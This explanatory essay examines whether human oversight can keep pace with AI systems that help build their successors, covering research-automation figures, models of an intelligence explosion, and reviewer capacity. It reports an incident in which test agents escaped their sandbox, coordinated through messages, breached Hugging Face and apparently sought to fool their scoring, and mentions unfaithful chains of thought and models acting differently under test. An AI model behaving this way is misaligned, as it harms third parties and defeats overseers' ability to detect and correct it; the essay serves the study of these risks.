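# Keeping Control of AI Systems That Rapidly Improve Themselves: The Oversight Problem and the Proposed Safeguards

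## What it means to steer AI systems that build their successors

In recursive self-improvement, artificial intelligence (AI) systems build or improve their successors, which then do the same work better. AI companies already use their models to write software, run experiments and prepare training data for later models, while people choose the goals and judge the results. If AI systems took over the choosing and judging too, each generation might arrive sooner than the last, and people would be responsible for systems that change faster than anyone can check them. Steering such systems requires oversight, meaning people's ability to see what AI systems do, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their intentions.

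### From one machine to many

The idea long predates any system that could carry it out. In a 1947 lecture, the computing pioneer Alan Turing described a machine's alteration of its own instructions as a mechanism for learning, but added that "this of course does not get us very far" (quoted in The Rio Times, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026). By 1951 he expected more, suggesting that a machine with human capabilities "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang quote this remark in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security.

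The mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known version of the argument in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could improve its own design, the improved version could do the same, and human intelligence would soon fall behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces today's discussion of recursive self-improvement back to his argument.

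Good's argument gives a reason to expect continued improvement, but it doesn't establish how fast that improvement would be. If every improvement were half as large as the one before, the improvements could continue forever and still add up to no more than twice the first. Writers today therefore include a time scale in the definition of an intelligence explosion. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2026 paper whose authors include researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI, defines it as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Good's reasoning can't settle whether one will happen, because that is an empirical question.

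Good also pictured a single machine. Experiments of roughly that kind have had modest results so far. The Rio Times described a preprint of November 2026 in which a model edited some of its own 27 billion weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Its best edit raised accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But the self-improvement was not recursive, because each session started again from the original weights and no gain built on an earlier one. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, Wen (2026) counts repeated optimisation as recursive only if a gain strengthens the system's capacity to produce further gains. Wen finds that some systems have managed this in limited settings, but that existing studies do not establish reliably accelerating improvement.

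AI companies are building something that looks rather different from Good's machine. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research and development, in which many AI systems collectively design the next generation. They distinguish this both from a single AI that edits itself and from today's research, where AI assists people. Their example starts with one AI that does world-class research at 100 times the pace of a human. Running 10,000 copies of it would, on paper, provide the labour of a million researchers. GovAI makes a similar comparison between the thousands of people who now work on the most advanced AI and the equivalent of millions more. Hendrycks and colleagues then consider an overall speedup of only ten times, which would still fit a decade of development into a year. That is a very small speedup for the labour of a million researchers,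 so the example allows for a lot of work that does not go faster when more researchers join.

A population of AI systems here means all the copies, versions, agents and successors that run, interact or descend from one another during development. An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a code editor. Populations of agents already exist. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, and that it analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* relays Anthropic's account of a test in which one engineer asked a model for a prototype operating system, and the model coordinated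 over 1,000 subagents for eight days to write it.

A population of AI systems contains lineages, which are chains of versions linked by training data, copied weights, merged models, or reused tools and memories. According to Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, as reported in Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), Claude helps to generate and process training data, runs automated evaluations and safety audits, and writes and reviews code for the next Claude. A flaw in one version can therefore reach its successor in several ways, and the tests that should catch it may depend on a model closely related to the one being tested. Models can also alter models outside their own lineage. In an experiment by MIT researchers, mentioned by The Rio Times, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised the small model's score on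 a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

### How much of the work AI does now

The available figures come mostly from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, which count their own work by their own methods.

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged into production that Anthropic's records can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines were auto-generated, not typed by a person. Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October, puts Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90%.

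The two percentages may measure different things, so the ten-point difference between them does not necessarily show growth over the summer. Anthropic did not define a "contribution" in the prospectus, as Infobae pointed out, and by June its leaders had already put the figure at 90% or more if scripts and experimental code were included.

The figures for code volume need the same care. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. For the third quarter, Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* gives an average of more than 45 times the 2024 level. Some of that jump could come from switching from the typical engineer to an average, which a few very heavy users can raise sharply. Anthropic itself said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.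 When it polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

Anthropic has a second measure, the R&D Automation Index, meant to cover all of its research rather than just code. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and builds, tests and deploys the solution with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3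 or above, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic derived the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method for this and that using AI to rate AI work carries its own risk.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely completed research and development tasks that would take its staff days. It called this level an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November, gives more modest figures for agents working without help. They completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. The two claims are compatible because a system that fails at most long tasks alone can still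 complete such tasks if a person helps when it gets stuck. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

Both companies have since raised their estimates of what their systems can do. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is the first model OpenAI has offered to the public that meets the "High" threshold for self-improvement in its internal risk framework. Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it could imminently reach what its safety policy defines as dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). The forecast is based on models Anthropic expects to have rather than its current ones.

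Outsiders have reason to doubt the exact levels reported, since Anthropic sells the coding tool whose success it reports and warned in its prospectus that no third party had verified several of its operating metrics. But it would be a mistake to dismiss the trend, because two rival companies, using different measures, both report that AI did much more of their research in the autumn of 2026 than in the spring, and that people remain necessary to that research.

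### Three ways the trend could go

*When AI builds itself*, written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for Anthropic, sets out three scenarios. In the first, the trend stalls and the exponential curves turn out to be S-curves, perhaps because good research judgement does not come from more data and computing power, or because chips and electricity run short. Favaro and Clark include this scenario for completeness but think it unlikely, since no capability they can measure has begun to level off.

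In the second scenario, gains compound under human direction. AI does most of the development work while people set research directions and judge results, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The steps that have not sped up then limit the overall pace, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. Human review of code has already become one such step at Anthropic. Favaro and Clark believe the evidence points towards this second scenario.

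The third scenario is full recursion, in which AI systems design their own successors, computing power largely determines the pace, and people move to checking the output of what the two authors call a "virtual lab". They are least certain about how alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, would fare here. The models might be aligned well enough to find solutions that people have missed, or to halt development if they found none. Alternatively, the rare misbehaviour of today's models might become more frequent and less understood with each generation until people lost control.

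The difference between the second and third scenarios is judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic tested its models' judgement at 129 points in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. The models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the proposal with the human's choice. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and its best of April 2026 won 64%. But at 127 other points, where the human's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The models are improving at this kind of judgement, but the test does not show that they match researchers.

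Some scientists doubt that the third scenario, full recursion, is near. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, noted in comments relayed in UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement* that systems have improved themselves through feedback for decades. He thinks it is far harder to build an AI that does research autonomously, develops its own training and hardware, and tests its results in the real world. Favaro and Clark would answer that most progress in AI is incremental and that their models do incremental work well. Bentley's objection is a reason to doubt full recursion, but a much weaker reason to doubt the second scenario, in which people already have to judge far more AI output than they can read.

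Neither company says it is aiming for full recursion without people. OpenAI asks readers not to take its reporting as a sign that it intends to pursue this, and Anthropic wrote in the amended prospectus that it does not expect to be able to safely let Claude build successive generations without meaningful human oversight. Yet Anthropic also presents the loop to investors as a source of compounding advantage, which gives it a commercial reason to keep handing more of the work to Claude.

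### What there is to steer

An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 helps to separate the things people might try to control. Claude-powered agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, over 800 cumulative hours and at a cost of roughly $18,000 in computing. (The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.)

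The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. People therefore controlled the systems' aims and the evaluator, meaning the test, person or model that determines which changes to keep. The pace depended mainly on how much computing Anthropic was willing to pay for. In a loop that builds successors, someone or something has to set the aims, choose which changes to keep and set the speed, and success with one does not guarantee the others. Models with good aims can still get worse if the evaluator rewards changes that score well but work badly. A sound evaluator that needs a month is of little use if a new version appears every week. A slower loop only gives people more time, which helps if they use it to improve the evaluator or find out what the models are actually aiming at.

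Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that any fixed technique could be enough to steer these systems. They distinguish "tame" problems, which have clear boundaries and criteria for success, from "wicked" ones, which are open-ended and in which each attempted solution can create new difficulties. They class making current AI systems follow instructions as tame. The wicked problems include how to "steer a population of rapidly evolving AIs during an intelligence recursion" and how to revise safeguards (the tests, monitors and defences that prevent or catch harmful behaviour) as the systems change. They also include using red teams, which are people or AI systems assigned to make a system fail, to search for failures that nobody has thought to test for. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the work to running a large institution, which needs continuing control because it can drift from its mission.

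Hendrycks and colleagues give several reasons for pessimism. To control a recursion, people must control its first step, and the safeguards on current systems are only somewhat reliable. Engineers usually learn by trial and error, but they mostly can't do so here, because repeated large-scale trials of the later stages would risk the disaster they are meant to prevent. People also could not return to a safer configuration once they had lost control. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that if people start a "full-throttle" recursion, even with the best existing safeguards, loss of control is "highly likely and the default".

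They offer no calculation for that probability, so it is best read as an informed judgement. The point about testing seems the hardest to answer, since better tests of today's models can't show directly how a much later generation will behave. But the conclusion also depends heavily on development being "full-throttle". If people stop to examine each generation before it builds the next, they regain some of the trial and error, and how much depends on the time between generations.

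## How fast the improvement loop could run

The time people get between generations of AI systems depends on two opposing effects. Better AI systems do more research, which brings the next improvement sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each one takes more work than the last. Economists have a standard model of this, and much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about the value of one number in it.

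The model covers software in a broad sense, including algorithms, training methods, data and the tools around an AI model, or roughly everything except the chips. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes this software loop from two others, in which AI improves chip technology and chip production. The software loop would probably come first because, as GovAI points out, a company can use an improved AI model for research almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. The calculations below therefore hold the stock of chips fixed, and any growth in computing power would add to the progress they estimate.

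### A model of the loop

Suppose AI systems already do all the research. If their software becomes twice as efficient, meaning it needs half the computing power to do the same work, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who together do twice as much research each month.

Let C be all the research effort so far, and let r, the returns to research, be the number of times S doubles each time C doubles. S then grows in proportion to C^r, so doubling S requires multiplying C by 2^(1/r). The next doubling requires multiplying C by the same factor, but C is already 2^(1/r) times larger, so this doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research. The AI workforce has also doubled by then, so it does research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

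If r is 1.5, each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.59 times as much research as the last, but the research runs twice as fast, so the doubling takes 0.79 times as long. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes about 3.2 months and the third about 2.5. Ten doublings take about a year and a half. By then the software is roughly 1,000 times as efficient as at the start and is improving ten times as fast.

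The outcome is very different if r is a little lower. These figures all assume a first doubling of four months:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | about 8 years | 23 months |
| 1 | 1 | 3 years 4 months | 4 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | about 1 year 5 months | 12 days |

When r is 1, the growing workforce offsets the growing difficulty, and progress continues at a steady rate. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1, though it never stops.

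### The jump at the start

In the table, the loop starts at roughly today's pace. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that it would start much faster because, shortly after AI systems can do all the research, companies could run orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human researchers today. Whether progress accelerated further after this initial jump would depend on r.

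GovAI estimates the size of this workforce from the number of tokens, or word fragments, that models produce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On one test of AI research skills, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is a human working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million AI researchers, and GovAI allows for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need no more computing power to run than today's.

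A low r would be much less reassuring if automation caused a large initial jump in the pace of progress. If progress became ten times as fast at the outset and r was 0.8, the pace would fall with every doubling, but the first ten doublings would take only about ten months. After that, software would still be improving nearly twice as fast as today.

The size of the jump is hard to predict, however. Twenty million researchers would duplicate much of each other's work and have a limited supply of chips for their experiments. GovAI leaves the jump out of its estimate of acceleration and starts from today's pace, which makes the estimate conservative in that one respect.

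### Where the estimates of r come from

Nobody has yet observed a loop in which AI systems do all the research, so estimates of r come from years when people did it. The estimates compare how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. For example, if effort doubled every year and software efficiency doubled every six months, r would be 2.

Forethought collected measurements of how quickly AI software has become more efficient. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell by a factor of 44, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency for language models doubled faster, about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. An informal analysis found that the cost of running language models halved every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper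 hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson estimated that efficiency doubled about every six months for both training and running. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which implies that r is above 1.

The estimates that GovAI uses come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which covers three subfields of AI research and measures effort by the number of different authors who had published in each. GovAI reports that their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. But their 90% probability ranges for the three subfields are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values at which the loop would slow down.

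To turn these estimates into a date, GovAI treats r as λ (lambda) divided by β (beta). λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. GovAI assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of training efficiency. The pace of progress would then rise tenfold in about 17 months, after which a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

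How soon the loop reaches a tenfold pace depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that they make it less than twice as fast, because researchers duplicate work and are hard to coordinate. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, as in the simple model above, the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months. If λ is 0.5, it takes more than three and a half years and 24 doublings, a fifteen-million-fold gain in efficiency, and the software might well reach physical limits first. So we could tell from an accurate estimate of r whether the loop accelerates, but not how soon the acceleration becomes dramatic.

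The estimates of r are also uncertain. The data come from a period when companies were rapidly adding computing power, and some of the gains that researchers attribute to better software may have depended on that. If so, the estimates are too high for a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips. The estimates also use training efficiency, although the number of AI researchers a company can run depends more directly on the cost of running a model. The estimates could instead be too low, because most leave out improvements made after the main training run, and those can be large. GovAI adds that economists have tested models of this kind on growth of a few percent a year, far below the growth the models are now being used to predict.

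Ho and Whitfill say that work on the subject has relied on "flawed data and models" and that this is the main reason experts disagree. On the existing evidence, r seems more likely to be above 1 than below it, but not by a margin anyone should rely on.

### What could hold the loop back

The simple model includes only labour, and its most serious omission is probably computing power for experiments. Better software lets a company run more experiments of a given size on the chips it has. But the company also uses better software to build larger and more capable models, and small experiments may not show what will work on those. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of useful experiments, however good the software becomes. GovAI cites an analysis by Whitfill and Wu which suggests that a software-driven explosion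 is impossible in that case.

Forethought is more optimistic. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms have let experiments and training runs use less compute in the past and could keep doing so. The objection therefore fails for experiments of a fixed size, but it still holds for experiments that must grow with the largest models, because the same efficiency gains make those models larger. The disagreement depends on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. Researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models in some cases, and a large AI workforce might find better ways to do it. GovAI considers the question open, which seems right given how little data there is.

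Training time is a separate constraint, because the training run for a leading model can last three months or more. In the example with r at 1.5, software is doubling in less than three months by the third doubling. To keep up, each training run would have to deliver several doublings, or AI systems would have to find most of their gains in other ways, such as training an existing model further or reaching the same level with a shorter run. GovAI found no direct evidence on how much these methods can achieve.

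Some tasks may also be hard to automate. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the work can't go any faster, the whole process can't go more than ten times as fast, even if the rest takes no time. So a tenfold speedup requires automating almost everything that now takes researchers' time, including judgements about which results to trust. GovAI cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which automation that spreads quickly enough can produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks. But the model includes progress in hardware as well as software, and nobody has measured which tasks will be hard to automate.

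Data could limit some abilities more than others. At the current rate of progress, AI companies will need more text than the internet contains sometime after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can quickly check whether an answer is right. AI research has some of the same advantage, since an agent can make a change and measure the result, but biology often requires slow physical experiments. An accelerating loop might therefore produce systems that are extremely good at improving AI before they are as good at anything else.

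### Why the curve would not go vertical

If r stays above 1, the simple model predicts a vertical asymptote, meaning that efficiency passes every finite level before a fixed date. This can't be literally true. With r at 1.5 and a first doubling that takes four months, the first ten doublings take about 17 and a half months, and the infinitely many later doublings all fit into the two months after that.

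Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite progress, and he accepts that a model can be useful for part of a curve even if it is wrong about the end. But he objects that the usual equations treat improvement as continuous, so that every small gain feeds back into research immediately. In a real loop, someone or something has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

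His main result is that an asymptote requires capability to grow without limit over successive generations, and generation times to shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. If generations take one month, then half a month, then a third of a month, and so on, the times shrink towards zero but their sum has no limit, so there is no asymptote. If each generation takes half as long as the last, the sum is finite and an asymptote is possible.

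Ord illustrates the second case with a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. In the model, AI systems do the research that doubles computer speed, and faster computers make those systems think faster. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The asymptote comes from the shrinking generation time. The gain per generation hardly matters, since an asymptote is possible even if each generation adds only a fixed amount.

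Generation times seem very unlikely to shrink to zero. Some loops are already very short, such as an agent that rewrites its own tools in seconds, but Ord expects these to run out of improvements quickly unless the underlying model changes too. Better methods for a main training run take months, and a successor to today's chip-making technology could take decades. AI could greatly shorten each of these times but still run into steps that need some minimum time.

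Capability can grow faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at a fixed date, for example if every generation takes a month and each gain is large enough relative to the last. Ord thinks another path is quite plausible, in which progress would begin at the steady exponential rate that human researchers produce and speed up as automation shortened each generation. Once the generation time reached its minimum, growth would settle into a new, faster exponential. It would eventually flatten as the systems reached the limits of their hardware, algorithms or training data.

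For oversight, how fast progress is during that machine-speed phase and how long the phase lasts matter more than the long-run limit. A loop that settled at ten times today's pace and ran for two years would produce as much progress as 20 years at today's pace. Ord's result makes the most extreme versions of the intelligence explosion less likely, but it does not establish the minimum generation time.

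### Whether the acceleration has begun

AI already does much of the work at the leading companies, so the loop may already be speeding up progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues analysed a threshold they call self-sustaining acceleration, which AI systems cross when they can make progress speed up without any growth in human labour, computing power for training or other outside inputs. Drawing on this work, GovAI concludes that the productivity gains so far fall short of what an intelligence explosion would need, but that gains from newer systems are probably getting close.

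Anthropic's forecast to investors that dramatic acceleration could be imminent fits that assessment, since it implies that the acceleration had not yet arrived.

Naam (2026), a futurist and science-fiction writer, makes the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September. He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's later figures are harder to describe that way, because agents completed twice the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks in November as in March. But completing more tasks is not the same as making faster progress, which is what matters for the loop.

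Progress is also hard to measure. The research organisation METR tracks the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. GovAI notes that this length used to double about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024, which on a simple extrapolation would put projects of several months within reach by mid-2028. Ord warns against reading too much into such a measure, because it would go to infinity if a system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's tests, even if the system still learned slowly from experience or lacked creativity. The apparent rate of progress also depends on the scale used. Chess computers have improved at a roughly steady rate on the game's rating system, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

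The lack of a clear acceleration today is therefore evidence, but weaker than it may appear. As long as people do some essential part of the work, their speed limits the whole process, and progress could look fairly steady until shortly before they are no longer needed. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar reason for doubting that experiments will soon settle the value of r. Models that can't do the whole job will run into diminishing returns in any experiment today, even if later models that can do the whole job would not. If that is right, the most informative evidence about r will arrive when the loop is already close to running by itself.

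### What happens during a three-month review

Suppose a safety review of a new system takes three months and development continues in the meantime. At today's pace, with efficiency doubling every four months, software becomes about 70% more efficient during the review. If r is 1, that figure never changes. If r is 0.8 and there is no jump at the start, it gradually falls, reaching about 10% after ten doublings.

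With r at 1.5, a review that begins at the start of the loop also finishes before the first doubling. One that begins a year later covers more than two doublings, so by the time the reviewers report, the latest software is almost five times as efficient as the system they reviewed. A review that begins once progress is ten times as fast as today would not finish before the model's asymptote, so the model is no longer useful by then. Ord's version gives a more sensible answer. If the pace levels off at ten times today's, three months bring two and a half years of progress at the current rate, and software becomes about 180 times as efficient during the review. The reviewers would have to finish in nine days to fall no further behind than they would today.

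If the company instead holds back the next generation until the review is complete, each generation takes at least three months. By Ord's theorem, that rules out an asymptote as long as no improvement goes through the loop in the meantime. The jump from one generation to the next could still be very large. At ten times today's pace, the company would also give up two and a half years of progress at the current rate during each review, while any competitor that skipped the review kept going.

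## Why human oversight could fall behind

A fast review helps only if the reviewers find what matters. They have to notice what the AI systems did, understand it, decide how to respond, and act. Delays add up because each step depends on the one before it. Reviewers can't judge work they haven't noticed, and they won't stop a system if they have mistakenly decided to leave it running.

### How much there is to see

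The June preprint *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates how much text AI agents doing research would produce and how much of it people could read. It assumes 10,000 agents that each generate 1,000 tokens a second, or about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand full-time staff who did nothing but read, at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, would average about 100 million words a day. The agents would write roughly 10,000 times as much as the staff could read. If the number of agents grows in line with the world's computing capacity, which has doubled every seven months since 2022, the ratio would reach a million by September 2030.

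A thousand tokens a second is a high figure because it describes agents that reason without a break on some of the newest chips. Lermen assumes that whenever one agent waits for an experiment, another uses its computing power. The test runs behind GovAI's estimate of the AI workforce averaged only about 17 tokens a second over a full eight hours. At that rate, 10,000 agents would write about 15 billion tokens a day, and the ratio would fall from 10,000 to between 100 and 200. The thousand readers would still miss more than 99% of the output.

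But reviewers may not need to read every word. Suppose one reviewer can check in an hour what an agent produces in ten hours. Checking the work of the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform would then take 3,000 reviewers at all times. Agents can work all 168 hours of the week and people work about 40, so Anthropic would need to employ about 12,600 reviewers for that platform alone.

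A team of 126 reviewers would be enough to check a random 1% of the output. But if one output in a thousand has a particular fault, 100 of every 100,000 outputs have it. The reviewers would check 1,000 of those 100,000 and, on average, see the fault once. The other 99 faulty outputs would go through unchecked.

How much this matters depends on how common the fault is, because sampling measures common mistakes well but is a poor way to catch a rare disaster. If each agent finishes one output an hour, 30,000 agents produce 100,000 outputs in less than three and a half hours, so the reviewers would probably learn about the fault within a day. A fault that occurs once in ten million outputs would appear in the sample about once in four years, after occurring 100 times.

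### Understanding what people see

Reviewers can read every line of a change and still miss what is wrong with it. Anthropic now produces so much code that reviewing it has become a bottleneck. In April, one engineer oversaw Claude while it shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors, work the engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic explains that people struggle to hold so much unfamiliar code in their heads at once, and the same difficulty presumably applies to anyone who has to check the fixes.

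An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they merge. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. This is a real improvement, because the people responsible had missed all of those bugs. But the other two thirds would still have reached users, and Anthropic gives no figure for how often the tool objects to code that is fine.

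Anthropic also reports that its staff correct Claude, or take over from it mid-task, less often than they did a year ago. It treats this as a sign that Claude's code works better, which is plausible. But Lermen points to research on other kinds of automation, in which people stopped double-checking a process once its first few results had been good. Better code and less checking would both lead to fewer corrections, so we can't tell from the falling rate which explanation is right. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

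Tests of a model's overall ability are reaching their limits too. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, which is near the most METR can measure without new tasks. Above that level, the tests can't distinguish a model that can complete two-day projects from one that can complete two-week projects. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, as Anthropic says it has recently, it will grow eightfold in a year, from two working days to more than three working weeks. METR would need test tasks of that length and evidence of how long they take people. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

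Reviewers can sometimes learn more from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Lermen cites a joint paper in which researchers from most of the major AI companies argue that this gives overseers an opportunity, because written reasoning is easier to inspect than a finished answer. But models don't always write down the reasoning they use, and there is some evidence that what they write reflects that reasoning less faithfully as they get larger and more capable. Researchers have also trained models to reason in internal numerical states instead of words. An AI system assigned to make its successor more efficient might adopt such a method, and people would lose a useful source of evidence even though nobody intended that.

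### How long it took OpenAI to respond

An incident in July 2026 gives a rare measurement of how long it takes in practice to see, understand, decide and act. OpenAI was testing AI agents on difficult cybersecurity tasks when some escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the research group Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack, running code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloading four private code repositories.

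OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report date the main events closely enough to show the delays:

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first leave messages for each other (12 May) | An internal team notices (late May) | about 2 weeks |
| An alert leads staff to the messages (27 June) | Breach of Hugging Face begins (11 July) | 14 days |
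| Breach begins (11 July) | OpenAI links it to its own agents (20 July) | 9 days |
| OpenAI makes the link (20 July) | It stops all training and use of the main model involved (25 July) | 5 days |
| OpenAI makes the link (20 July) | It shuts down one more version it had missed (29 July) | 9 days |

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble well before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff who responded to the alert on 27 June traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, but decided that it did not need to stop. After an outage and another alert, OpenAI took the affected service offline on 5 July and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It restarted the evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents were exchanging messages again and had regained internet access.

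OpenAI says the leaders who handled the response in early July did not know about the message board or realise how significant the agents' communication was. Some of their colleagues had known about it since May. More monitoring would have solved that problem only if it also brought the information to people who could interpret and act on it.

Hugging Face detected the breach itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, about unusual activity inside its network. Its staff connected this activity to the breach a day later, after they found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI might well have taken longer if its agents had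 attacked a company with weaker security.

Finding out why the agents had done it took longer still. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were trying to get the solutions to the test. On 26 August, METR concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored, so that they could fool the scoring system. Hiding the answers more carefully would help if OpenAI's explanation were right, but it would do little to stop agents from trying to deceive whoever marks their work.

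Even METR's investigation was limited. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 extremely long agent transcripts, so they had to leave much of the analysis to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents". According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including working out which training runs had encouraged the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

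If AI development ran at ten times today's pace, AI would advance as much in the nine days between the start of the breach and OpenAI's discovery of it as it now does in three months. In the 36 days between OpenAI's first explanation and METR's, it would advance by about a year's worth. AI companies might have trained several new versions by then, some with help from the systems under investigation.

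OpenAI could probably shorten some of these delays easily. It ran the evaluation without the safeguards that protect its public products. When it later applied one of them, an automated review system, to records of the incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and changed how it responds to incidents. This was also a single incident in a cybersecurity test, so it would be unwise to treat nine days as a typical delay. But the alert on 27 June did reach a person, whose colleagues then had two weeks to stop the evaluation before the breach.

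### What happens if correction lags

Delays are more dangerous if uncorrected systems help build the next ones. EleutherAI, a research group, has published a mathematical model of this process. It divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI into cooperative work, which supports human oversight, and uncooperative work, which undermines it. Each kind tends to produce successors that affect oversight in the same way.

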